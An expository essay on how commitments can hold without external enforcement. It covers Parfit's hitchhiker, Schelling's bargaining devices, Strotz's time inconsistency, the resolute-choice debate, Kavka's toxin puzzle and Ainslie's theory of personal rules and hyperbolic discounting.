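# Commitments over time that logic, not force, makes reliable

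## The problem of keeping a commitment that nothing outside the agent enforces

A commitment settles in advance what an agent will do. People, firms and governments make commitments because others act on them. A bank lends money because the borrower promises to repay it, and a government may refrain from an attack because it expects retaliation. With many commitments, the agent benefits when others believe it will act in a certain way, but when the time comes to act, it has nothing more to gain from their belief and would be better off not following through. The usual remedy is a contract, deposit or lock that punishes a breach or makes one impossible. Decision theorists and game theorists have also asked whether a commitment can hold without any such device, because of how the agent decides, and whether others could have good reason to rely on it.

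### The driver in the desert

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. A stranger, the only other driver for miles, stops. The traveller cannot pay him on the spot, so he promises a large reward on arrival if the stranger drives him home. But the traveller cannot lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him than not paying. He therefore knows that he would break the promise, and the driver can tell, so the traveller spends the night in the desert.

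Later versions move the payment to a town and raise the stakes to life and death. In the article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, which treats the case as a problem for decision theory, the driver questions the traveller and watches his face, and the payment is $1,000.

Backward induction, the usual method for solving a game played in stages, shows why the promise fails. It starts with the last decision and works back to the first. The traveller makes the last decision in town, where the driver has no means of collecting. He has already been rescued and is better off keeping the $1,000, so he keeps it. The driver, who decides before that, foresees that the trip will take time and fuel and earn him nothing, so he drives on. The traveller's first decision is whether to promise payment, but a promise doesn't change what he would gain or lose by paying in town, so it doesn't change the driver's forecast.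 The argument assumes only that each man does what is best for him from the point he has reached, and that the driver knows this about the traveller.

Parfit argues that the traveller in the desert cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would be better for him. He has the traveller explain, "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." To form the decision, the traveller must believe that he is sometimes willing to act in ways that are worse for him, and Parfit assumes that he would believe this only if it were true. He would therefore have needed to be trustworthy beforehand, disposed to keep promises even at his own expense.

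Parfit argues that, on the self-interest theory, the traveller has most reason to make himself trustworthy if he can, but still acts irrationally whenever he then pays at a loss. He calls the theory "indirectly self-defeating" because some people do worse by its standard if they never act against their own interest. He denies that it fails on its own terms, since it also implies that those people should change their disposition. Much of the later argument is about whether one can hold both that the disposition is worth acquiring and that the acts it produces are mistakes.

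Causal decision theory, in which an agent weighs each act by its effects, does not help the traveller either. According to *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an agent who follows this theory dies in the desert because it knows how its future self will reason in the city. Even if the driver reads faces only fairly well, a policy of paying can be worth more to the traveller than a policy of keeping the money.

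Economists judge a plan either *ex ante*, before the relevant information or benefit arrives, or *ex post*, afterwards. The traveller's best plan ex ante is to ride and pay, but ex post he does best to keep the money. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent later prefers to depart from the plan it earlier judged best, although nothing unforeseen has happened. A commitment is credible when the other party has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out, and the traveller's promise gives the driver no such reason.

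### Binding oneself against other people

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a central idea in the theory of bargaining. He argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If both sides know these figures, the buyer's insistence on $16,000 is hard to believe, because he would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would now refuse to pay it, and he can prove this by showing the seller the bet.

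Schelling accepts the backward reasoning that defeats the traveller, but changes what the agent stands to gain or lose at the last stage. He argues that a threat to do something mutually harmful has no effect unless the person making it can rearrange or display his incentives so that he would have reason to carry it out when the time came. Promises raise the same difficulty and are more expensive, because the traveller whose promise works still has to pay the $1,000, while a threat that works never has to be carried out.

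One legal remedy is the "right" to be sued, which, Schelling points out, textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation. A firm that others cannot sue will find it hard to borrow or sign contracts, because it has no way to make its promises believable. Where no such remedy exists, a bargain that both sides want may collapse. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would gladly release his prisoner if the prisoner could bind himself not to inform. The prisoner would gladly do so, but neither can find a way. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of his captor.

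### Binding oneself against one's later self

At almost the same time another economist, Robert Strotz, found the problem within a single person. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined somebody who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period and may revise the plan as time passes. At date τ the person values a plan C by the sum

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt,

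where u is the satisfaction that consumption gives at date t and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is from the present. As the present moves forward, the weights move with it. Strotz showed that the person will in general abandon the plan that was best at the start, even if every expectation about future income and tastes has proved correct.

Suppose someone values a benefit in full today, at 0.5 if it is a year away and at 0.4 if it is two years away. He can have 10 units next year or 15 the year after. Today these are worth 5 and 6 to him, so he plans to wait. A year later the 10 units are immediate and worth 10, while the 15 are a year away and worth 7.5, so he takes the 10, although nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that only weights of the form λ(t) = k^t, for a constant k, rule out such reversals. These weights discount the future at a fixed rate, so the relative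 importance of two future years stays the same as they draw nearer.

A person who sees the conflict coming has two strategies, according to Strotz. He can precommit, either by closing off the later option or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz mentions savings clubs that pay low interest, and says that he took his own salary in twelve instalments when he could have taken it in nine and earned interest. The other strategy is consistent planning, in which the person discards every plan he knows he will not follow and picks the best of the rest. This is backward induction applied to oneself, and it can leave him worse off. A traveller in the desert who plans this way discards "ride and pay" and spends the night outdoors. Precommitment also has a drawback, because it removes options that a person may later want. Strotz thought people would use it far more often if they were sure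 of their future tastes and opportunities.

Strotz's consumer is inconsistent because he changes how he weighs the same two benefits. The traveller has wanted both rescue and money all along, and he departs from the plan because he has already been rescued.

Strotz opened his paper with the most famous precommitment in literature. In A. T. Murray's 1919 translation of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Odysseus (philosophers tend to use the Latin form, Ulysses) that the Sirens' song lures every man who hears it to his death. On her advice, he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to add more rope if he begs for release. When the song begins, he wants to go and signals to the men to untie him, but two of them tie him tighter. The ropes and the deafened crew enforce his earlier judgement. Without the ropes, he would have acted on his later preference,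 which is as strong as he feared.

### Physical and logical enforcement

If only external constraints can make an agent keep a commitment, then commitment in the strict sense adds little to the theory of choice. Andreou presents this worry as a dilemma in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Committing to an option looks redundant if one will prefer it anyway and irrational if one will not. Yet some benefits of cooperation and self-control are available only to agents capable of the apparently irrational kind of commitment.

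Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, retells the Ulysses story to distinguish two kinds of commitment. Ulysses is walking home from the office and will pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends are drinking. He now prefers to go home, but he expects to prefer the bar when they call out to him, even though his ability to reason will be intact. The philosopher Jon Elster held that a rational person in this position must limit his later options in advance, for instance by taking a route that avoids the bar. Verbeek calls this causal commitment. In rational commitment, Ulysses only decides to go home. He can still walk into the bar, but given his decision it is no longer rational for him to do so.

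Scott Shapiro holds that a genuine decision itself removes the other option. Verbeek objects that this would make weakness of will curable by decision alone. But people do decide sincerely and then fail, and we blame them for it. Verbeek also objects that Shapiro's view explains why Ulysses *cannot* enter the bar, when the question was why he *should* not.

Verbeek's contrast corresponds to the distinction between physical and logical enforcement, though both of these terms are broader than his. Physical enforcement is anything outside the decision that prevents the agent from breaking a commitment or makes breaking it worse for the agent. Under logical enforcement, the agent could break the commitment without being punished, but the commitment holds because of how the agent's choice is related to its own decision rule, to a prediction or to a proof. Verbeek's defence of rational commitment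 does not cover the desert case, because it relies on Ulysses' distrust of the judgement he will make under pressure outside the bar. The traveller in town has no such reason for distrust, since he correctly sees that paying will bring him nothing.

Courts, reputation, deposits and smart contracts are all physical commitment devices, or social ones that work in the same way. The test is whether the agent would still have reason to perform if the device disappeared just before the moment of action. A traveller who has signed an enforceable contract pays because a lawsuit would cost him more. One who has left his watch with the driver pays to get it back. A smart contract, a program that transfers money automatically when a stated condition is met, can remove his choice altogether, much as the ropes did for Odysseus. Reputation is less tangible, but failing to pay would still hurt him in later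 dealings with people who had heard about it. Even guilt changes the case if it makes keeping the money worse for him than paying, because then he has no temptation to resist.

These devices do not always work. Schelling observes that in the house example, the seller can look for the third party and pay him a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Reputation works only if others learn both what the agent committed to and what he did. Some breaches cannot be detected. For example, someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot cannot check how the voter voted, and may have to make the payment depend on who wins the election.

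Schelling also proposes dividing a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither party ever risks more than one instalment and each has future gains to protect. But if both know which instalment is the last, neither has future gains to lose by cheating on it. Strict backward induction then removes the reason to honour the one before it, and so on back to the first.

### Whether the agent will perform, and whether anyone can know it

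A commitment can fail because the agent will not carry it out, or because the other party cannot tell that he will. Parfit's story isolates the first failure, because the driver can read the traveller's face and correctly predicts that he will not pay. A trustworthy man whose face was just as readable would get home. If his face were unreadable, he may still spend the night in the desert, while an accomplished liar would get a lift without paying. Schelling's prisoner may sincerely intend to keep silent, but this does not help him because his captor cannot tell.

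Physical devices tend both to make an agent keep a commitment and to show other people that it will. The bet that stops the buyer from paying more is also a document he can show to the seller. Logical enforcement can make an agent keep a commitment without giving others this evidence, because it depends on how the agent decides, which other people cannot ordinarily inspect. An argument that it is rational to keep a commitment therefore does not explain how anyone else would recognise an agent who reasons this way.

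### The Prisoner's Dilemma

When both parties are tempted to default, the problem becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Andreou's version, two bank robbers each face two years in prison on a firearms charge, or twelve if there is proof of the robbery. The district attorney offers each a year off for evidence against the other. Each robber shortens his own sentence by a year if he talks, whatever his partner does. Both therefore talk and serve eleven years each, instead of the two they would have served if both had stayed silent.

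The payoffs below have the same structure. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and higher numbers are better.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets more by defecting than by cooperating: 3 rather than 2 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects. This makes defection a dominant strategy, but if both players defect, each gets 0 when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

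A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing his strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, s* is an equilibrium if uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ′, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative strategy sᵢ′, where s*₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, describe it as a self-enforcing agreement. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. Nor is an outcome where only one player defects, because the other can move from −1 to 0 by defecting too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 0 to −1, and it is the only one in the game.

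The two players may also be one person at different times. Andreou describes somebody who needs to save small amounts over many years for a comfortable retirement. On each payday she would like to spend and have her future selves save, and if she expects them not to save, she expects her own contribution to be wasted. Each self would prefer that all of them save rather than none, but none has a reason to start.

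The desert story has the same payoffs, but the players move in sequence. If the driver leaves, both men get 0. If he gives the lift and the traveller pays, both get 2, and if the traveller keeps the money, he gets 3 and the driver gets −1. The driver expects the traveller to keep the money, so he leaves. Schelling analysed a game of this structure and concluded that if one player can bind himself not to cheat, the other can safely move first, whereas players who move simultaneously must both be able to make enforceable promises. A player who is bound to cooperate whatever happens gives the other a reason to defect and collect 3, so he needs to commit to cooperating only if the other does. Programs that read each other's code can make such conditional commitments.

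## Plans as reasons: carrying out what one resolved to do

A person who decides on Monday what to do on Friday could do it because that was the plan. Standard theories of rational choice give the plan no weight of its own. Under these theories, the person should choose the best option available on Friday, whether or not they planned it. The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman have argued that an earlier decision can affect what it is rational to do later. If they are right, an agent can commit to a future action without physical restraint or a contract. They disagree, though, about which plans a rational agent keeps.

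### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Verbeek's Ulysses wants to go home from the office but will prefer the bar once his friends call to him. Suppose he picks a route at the first decision node, in the office. The long route avoids the bar and takes him home. The short route leads to a second node outside the bar, where he either walks on or goes in. He values the three possible evenings as follows, first in the office and then outside the bar.

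| Evening | Judged in the office | Judged outside the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, then home | 10 | 6 |
| Long route home | 7 | 3 |
| Short route, then the bar | 4 | 9 |

A naive chooser picks the plan he now likes best and assumes he will follow it. In the office, he plans to take the short route and go home, which he values at 10. Outside the bar, he reconsiders and now values going in at 9 and going home at 6. He goes in, and so ends up with the evening he ranked last when he set out.

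A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will go in at the second node, so for him the short route is worth only 4. He takes the long route and gets 7. This is Strotz's consistent planning, with a precommitment in which he gives up 3 units, the difference between the two ways home.

A resolute chooser adopts the plan worth 10, takes the short route, and walks past the bar because he resolved to. At that moment he chooses an evening he values at 6 over one he values at 9.

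McClennen defended resolute choice on pragmatic grounds in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). The sophisticated chooser gives something up to protect himself from his own later decision, and the resolute chooser doesn't have to. In this example, the resolute evening beats the sophisticated one by both judgements, 10 to 7 in the office and 6 to 3 outside the bar, so Ulysses in the office and Ulysses outside the bar would both do better if they could coordinate on the short route home. To make this possible, McClennen gives up the principle of separability, which requires an agent at the second node to choose as he would if the tree began there. According to McClennen, Ulysses has a reason to walk on that a stranger with the same tastes would lack outside the bar, because Ulysses is there as part of a plan.

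The difficulty is that Ulysses can no longer take the long route once he is outside the bar. He can agree that the plan was better than the long route and still point out that going in is better than following the plan. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a related worry, that strong resolution leaves the agent too little to do when it is time to act, as if he were a machine locked into its plan.

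### Gauthier's comparison with never having committed

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, reaches a similar conclusion from a case in which nobody's tastes change, adapted from Hume's story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and each would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help first only if he expects help in return. But the first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, helping the neighbour would take work and bring him nothing. The neighbour, like the driver in the desert, is a good judge of sincerity, so he doesn't expect the help to be returned, and the first farmer harvests alone.

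Gauthier thinks the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer's life would go best if he gave a sincere assurance and then broke it. This could happen, since people change their minds, but he cannot choose it as a course of action, because to give a sincere assurance he must intend to honour it. The best complete course of action he can choose is to give the assurance and then help. Gauthier holds that this gives the farmer sufficient reason to help when the time comes.

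The resulting test compares keeping the commitment with never having made one. Let V stand for how well the agent's life goes as a whole. In the farmer's case

V(commit and break) > V(commit and keep) > V(never commit).

On the orthodox view, he should break the assurance because of the first inequality, but Gauthier holds that he should keep it because of the second. With the payoffs from the earlier desert example, Gauthier's view implies that the traveller should pay, because he gets 2 if he rides and pays and 0 if the driver leaves.

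Parfit would reply that the traveller should acquire the disposition to pay, though paying remains irrational. Gauthier concedes that such a position involves no formal contradiction, but objects that it makes rational deliberation defeat its own aim. He proposes to judge a way of deliberating by everything it does for the agent's life, including the actions it makes possible, and to call an action rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. A farmer who deliberates in Gauthier's way can give assurances that the orthodox farmer cannot.

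Some plans that looked good at the start fail the test. Gauthier imagines a farmer whose neighbour stops sharing the upkeep of a lane. The farmer threatens to let the lane decay, although he would rather maintain it alone. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he is worse off than if he had never made it. Carrying it out therefore fails the test and, since he knows this, he cannot sincerely make the threat. Gauthier had earlier defended the rationality of deterrence but withdrew that defence.

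Risk causes trouble for assurances too. In another of Gauthier's examples, the farmer gets 5 if his neighbour does not help him. If both help, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and he learns which before he has to return the help. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, so it seems worth giving. But in the unlucky case, honouring it leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without it, so under the test he need not honour it. An assurance that holds only in the lucky case is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbour, who can get 9 by not helping. The neighbour therefore declines to help, and the farmer gets 5.

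Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. A firm may lose by retaliating against a particular price cut and still be better off than if it had never adopted a policy of retaliation. This lets an agent keep more commitments, and updateless choice, which judges whole policies from an earlier state of belief, extends the range further. Finkelstein argues that pragmatic theories have difficulty with risky assurances as well as with threats, and considers a different remedy, which counts a chance of a benefit as a benefit. The unlucky farmer would then have gained something from his assurance.

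Parfit (2001) objects that the comparison gives past benefits too much weight. He imagines that he made himself into someone who ignores threats, and that this saved his life. Somebody now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. His life has still gone better than it would have without the disposition, so on Gauthier's view he should refuse and die. Parfit grants that staying loyal to such a disposition has some appeal in the case of promises, but in the coconut case it looks like a mistake. A defender of Gauthier has to explain how the two cases differ.

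### Bratman's account of intentions

In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), Bratman starts from the fact that people have little time to reason and make mistakes under pressure, so they cannot decide what to do from scratch at every moment. Instead, they settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in as time passes and carry them out.

Verbeek, who builds on this theory, illustrates it with a trip to a conference. The decision to go leaves open which sessions to attend and what to eat for breakfast. It also raises the question of how to get there and rules out attending a faculty meeting on the same day. Such an intention ends deliberation, but only if it is fairly stable, since a person who reopened every decision would gain nothing by planning. Without new information, a planner normally has no reason to reconsider.

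Stability cannot mean keeping every plan, so Bratman adds a condition about regret. Ulysses should stick to his resolution to go home if he will be glad at the end of the plan that he did, and would regret it if he did not. If by the next morning he again sees the evening as he saw it in the office, both conditions hold, and his preference outside the bar was a passing one that he should have resisted.

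Bratman gives plans less authority than McClennen does. He describes both views as versions of two-tier consequentialism, which judges general ways of planning by their results and particular acts by whether they fit those ways of planning. He restricts his own version to avoid something like "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's charge against people who follow a useful rule even when breaking it would be better. He also conjectures that McClennen's unrestricted version may suit artificial planners with limited resources better than it suits reflective human beings.

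### The toxin puzzle

At the bar, all three philosophers can tell Ulysses to walk on, but *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that divides them. An eccentric billionaire shows a man a vial of toxin that would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man will receive a million dollars by ten tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that he trusts will detect whether he has the intention. Nothing he does in the afternoon can change whether he has been paid, and he is free to keep the money without drinking the toxin.

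He cannot win by planning to form the intention to drink and then drop it, because someone who plans to change his mind does not intend to drink. The contract forbids him to hire a hypnotist, forget the relevant facts, or arrange outside incentives, such as an agreement to give all his assets to his least favourite political party if he fails to drink. He has no evidence that past winners were the people who drank.

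Suppose he would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If he intends to drink and does so, he comes out $990,000 ahead. If he never forms the intention, he gets nothing. But in the afternoon, whatever his bank balance, drinking costs him the equivalent of $10,000 and brings him nothing.

The argument that he cannot win rests on two premises. The first is that a clear-headed person can intend an act only if he expects to have sufficient reason to do it when the time comes. The second is that his reasons at that time depend only on the act's consequences from then on. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes call roughly these two ideas the "linking principle" and the "standard view". According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention simply by deciding to, though Gauthier and McClennen are the most prominent dissenters.

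Kavka accepts both premises. He takes intentions to be dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and the man has no reason to drink. If an intention were instead a command that one gives oneself, the man could watch the clock and give it at midnight. Kavka compares intentions with beliefs. A reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true, and likewise a million dollars for intending to drink is not a reason to drink.

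Gauthier keeps the first premise and rejects the second. The man who drinks is $990,000 better off than if he had never formed the intention, so drinking passes the test. He can see this in advance, so nothing prevents him from intending to drink. To support this answer, Gauthier imagines that the billionaire lets the man earn the money another way. The man could have himself tied to a couch overnight, with a tube in his mouth that would release the toxin in the morning. Most people would think a million dollars worth both the bad night and the illness. Gauthier argues that deciding to drink is better still, because it avoids the night on the couch. But the man on the couch has no decision to make in the morning, and the dispute is about whether someone who is free to refuse the toxin has a reason to drink it.

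Bratman agrees with Kavka about the outcome. If the man drinks, he will be ill at the end of the plan, will have gained nothing by drinking, and will not be glad that he stuck to the plan. If he does not drink, he will not regret it. Both halves of Bratman's condition fail, so the man cannot expect his intention to drink to be stable and cannot rationally form it.

| | Ground for keeping a plan | Ulysses outside the bar | The toxin |
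|---|---|---|---|
| **McClennen** | The agent resolved on it as the best plan | Goes home | Drinks |
| **Gauthier** | Keeping it beats never having committed | Goes home | Drinks |
| **Bratman** | The agent will be glad to have kept it and would regret dropping it | Goes home | Does not drink |

Gauthier's entry for Ulysses depends on what would have happened without the commitment. If Ulysses would otherwise have taken the long route, walking on is better by either judgement. If he would otherwise have drifted into the bar, walking on is better by his judgement in the office (10 to 4) but worse by his judgement now (6 to 9). Gauthier sets aside changes in the agent's values, so he does not say which judgement should count.

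### Trusting one's earlier self

Bratman's condition may still be too permissive. Hinchman's *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) changes the toxin story so that the man has to give an important lecture the next afternoon. He has just thought of a serious objection to his argument and needs every hour to deal with it. Thinking again about the toxin would be worse for him than the illness, which will not start until the evening. He can expect to be glad if he drinks without reconsidering and to regret whatever leads him to reconsider, so his case meets both halves of Bratman's condition.

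Hinchman maintains that the man still cannot intend to drink. The revised story is in effect two toxin puzzles, with one reward for forming the intention and another for keeping it, and neither reward comes from drinking. It is reasonable for the man not to reopen the question, but that does not make it reasonable for him to drink. This verdict is open to dispute, since Hinchman himself defended the opposite one in an earlier article.

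Hinchman proposes that to intend something is to invite one's later self to trust the decision. The later self accepts by acting without deliberating again, while staying alert to signs that the decision was unsound. To form an intention, a person must expect not to regret this trust. Ulysses can expect that, because the next morning he will be glad he relied on what he decided in the office, but the toxin drinker cannot, because he expects to find that he made himself ill for nothing. In *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* (2017), Hinchman adds that a person who commits himself expects his later self to be "swept along" by a story it understands itself to be part of. This would explain how following through can be rational for someone who would drop the plan if he thought about it again.

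### Whether a decision can create a reason

All these accounts face the bootstrapping objection. If Ulysses has a reason to go home because he decided to, he seems to have created a reason out of nothing. Buying a non-refundable ticket to a conference changes the circumstances that bear on whether to go, but Ulysses's decision changes nothing about his home or the bar. If a decision alone could justify an act, people could make foolish acts reasonable by deciding on them.

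Verbeek examines two attempts to avoid the charge. The philosopher John Broome distinguishes reasons, which can outweigh one another, from requirements, which are strict. On his view, Ulysses' decision puts him under a requirement either to go home or to give up the decision, but gives him no reason to go home. Verbeek objects that this leaves plans without any stability, because when Ulysses is outside the bar, he can satisfy the requirement by changing his mind.

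Govert den Hartogh compares a past decision to a doctor's advice. A patient takes antibiotics on the doctor's orders because the doctor is better placed to judge what will help. An earlier decision has the same kind of authority if the earlier self was better placed to judge. On this view, the decision does not create a reason from nothing, since Ulysses already had a reason to avoid last-minute mistakes. Verbeek accepts this for Ulysses but denies that it covers every case.

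Verbeek's counterexample is a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. The coin lands tails, so fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane. If she had made the opposite decision, it would have been fair to give it to Peter. Broome replied in conversation that the reason comes from the fact that Peter would have got the treat on heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because of what the mother decided. He concludes that people sometimes create reasons by deciding, and that planners need not be embarrassed by this.

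The example does show that a decision can create a reason, but the mother was indifferent between the children, so she gives up nothing by keeping to her decision. The toxin drinker and the traveller in town each have a substantial reason against doing what they decided, and a defence of their plans has to show that the decision outweighs or excludes that reason. Den Hartogh's example of the doctor does not provide such a defence, because neither man was better placed to judge the act when he made the decision than later. Verbeek also limits the kind of commitment he defends for Ulysses. An eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting, and expects to feel otherwise at sixteen, should not resolve to avoid them for life, because he foresees a real change in what is good for him and has no reason to distrust his later judgement.

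### Whether the resolute chooser acts irrationally

Another objection is a dilemma about Ulysses walking past the bar. If he prefers at that moment to go home, his resolution has changed his preferences and he is making an ordinary choice. If he does not, he is choosing what he thinks is worse, which looks plainly irrational.

The first half is most convincing if preference is defined by choice. Verbeek reports that Jon Elster held that an agent prefers one thing to another if and only if he chooses it when offered both. On that definition, nobody can choose against his preference. Verbeek sides with the economist Amartya Sen and treats preferences as comparative judgements of value. Andreou also takes them to be comparative evaluations, and notes that a choice may instead come from habit or from following through on a plan without deliberating. On this view, Ulysses can judge that going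 into the bar is better and still walk past without having changed his preferences, though he still needs to show that he is not irrational.

Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan that one believes conflicts with one's present preferences, and she surveys two main defences of it. One is to argue that it can be rational not to reconsider. Hinchman's lecture case suggests that this is not enough, since someone can have good reason not to reopen a question and still lack a reason for the act itself. The other is to argue that a way of deliberating is beneficial and then defend the acts it recommends, as Gauthier does.

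Andreou's contribution bears on the second line. She points out that what a person is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond it. Someone saving for retirement is doing so even on days when they deposit nothing. An act or a way of deliberating can therefore be evaluated as a whole or stage by stage. Andreou suggests that the verdicts on the act and the deliberation conflict only when one judges the way of deliberating as a whole and the act at its own moment. In the toxin case, intending to drink and then drinking is better as a whole than doing neither. Judged stage by stage, drinking is a bad last stage, but continuing in the afternoon to deliberate in a way that leads to drinking is also bad. This removes the appearance that a rational way of thinking can produce an irrational act. It does not settle which evaluation the man holding the vial should use, and Gauthier and Kavka disagree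 about that.

Andreou argues that if rational resoluteness is possible, precommitment devices may be needlessly roundabout. A rational agent could simply resolve to cooperate or exercise self-control and then do so. Only agents who are irrationally irresolute would need the devices.

### An agent for whom the decision still counts

The philosopher David Velleman tried to find a reason for sincere commitment in the nature of agency. Suppose a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma promises to cooperate but plans to defect. When he pictures this plan from the other player's point of view, he must picture the other player seeing through it, which makes the plan pointless. If he then pictures himself giving it up, the deception might work after all, so his reasoning never settles. Velleman holds that an agent needs a stable understanding of what he is doing, and that acting honestly provides one. He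 allows that very large gains or losses can outweigh this reason.

Hinchman answers that the player does not need to make sense to the person he is deceiving. His plan is intelligible because it would make sense to an accomplice, real or imagined. Agency as such therefore gives him no reason to make only sincere commitments to others. But a person cannot enlist his future self as an accomplice in manipulating the self that will act in between, because all three are the same agent. His decision has to be one he can later stand by.

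This limits how far Hinchman's and Bratman's accounts can help the traveller in the desert. His promise resembles the intention to drink the toxin, because the whole benefit comes before he has to act on it, and at the end of the plan he will wish he had kept the money. By Bratman's test he has no ground for keeping the plan, so he cannot sincerely make the promise. On McClennen's and Gauthier's accounts he can promise and pay, but only if he already treats his past resolutions as reasons. As Parfit argued, he cannot become trustworthy just by deciding to in the desert.

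## Personal rules: how one lapse predicts the next

*Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) describes someone choosing between jogging in wind and rain and staying in bed for another hour. Missing one run would make no noticeable difference to her fitness, and bed is more pleasant, yet she may still get up. The psychiatrist George Ainslie's proposed explanation is that what she does today is her best evidence of what she will do on later mornings. If she stays in bed, she has to expect to stay there on many other days too, so she may get up to avoid losing the whole series of runs.

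McClennen and Gauthier treat the jogger's earlier resolution as a reason to act, but Ainslie does not. His proposal applies only to choices that recur, so it is little help to the traveller in the desert, who decides just once whether to pay.

### Hyperbolic discounting and linked choices

Strotz had shown that only a constant rate of discounting rules out reversals of preference. Ainslie holds that people and other animals do not discount at a constant rate. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, write the value V of a delayed reward as

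V = A/(1 + kD),

where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts. This is hyperbolic discounting. Value falls quickly over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that.

Early evidence came from pigeons, whose choices between two sources of food depended on how soon each delivered it. Ainslie pointed out that this pattern implies that preferences can reverse. In 1974 he found that pigeons were more likely to choose a larger, later reward in advance if doing so kept them from switching to the smaller one when it came within reach.

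Suppose k is 1 per day, and a man can have 60 now or 100 a day later. The 100 is worth 100/2 = 50 to him, so he takes the 60. A day earlier, he would have valued the two at 30 and 33.3 and planned to wait. Now suppose he faces the same choice every two days, four times in all. The table gives the value of each reward to him today.

| Choice offered | Take 60 at once | Wait a day for 100 |
|---|---|---|
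| Today | 60 | 50 |
| Day 2 | 20 | 25 |
| Day 4 | 12 | 16.7 |
| Day 6 | 8.6 | 12.5 |
| **Total** | **100.6** | **104.2** |

If he has to choose one column for the whole series, he waits. Three choices would not quite have been enough, since waiting would have totaled 91.7 against 92 for not waiting. Linking helps because he already prefers the larger reward in every pair except today's. Linking changes nothing for someone who discounts at a constant rate, because the ratio between the two rewards' discounted values is the same in every row, so whichever is better in one row is better in total.

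But the man is free to choose differently each time. Waiting today means giving up 10, while waiting on all three later occasions is worth 13.6 more to him than lapsing on them. Waiting today is worthwhile only if a lapse would lower his chance of waiting on each later occasion by at least 74 percentage points (10/13.6). With ten choices instead of four, about 35 points would be enough. A rule is easier to keep when the series is long and each choice is a good predictor of the rest.

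Ainslie calls this process intertemporal bargaining. The man's successive selves are in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each would like to take the 60 and have the others wait. Each waits only if waiting looks more valuable at the moment of choice. In *"Eyes Open" Self Control* (2012), Ainslie argues that this bargaining requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with conflicting goals. He grants that it makes behaviour harder to predict from incentives alone, because the man may wait or give in when offered the same rewards, depending on whether he expects to keep waiting.

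### Experiments on linked choices

Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello (2001) that comes close to testing this. The experimenters first used auctions to find two sums of money for each participant, such that the participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller one in 10. They then offered the immediate choice again and truthfully told participants that the same offer would return after 10, 20, 30 and 40 days. Participants could choose differently each time.

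Knowing about the later choices led 33 per cent of participants to switch to the larger sum. When the experimenters also told participants that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time, 46 per cent switched, but the sample was too small to rule out chance for the increase. When a single choice fixed all five outcomes, 84 per cent switched. Most participants therefore preferred the larger sums when they could choose the whole series at once, but far fewer treated today's choice as settling the later ones when they were still free to choose each time.

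Ainslie and Monterosso (2003) found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger reward when one choice determined a series of rewards. The rats could not break the series after choosing it, so the result supports the idea that animals add up the discounted rewards, but not the idea that they treat a choice as a precedent.

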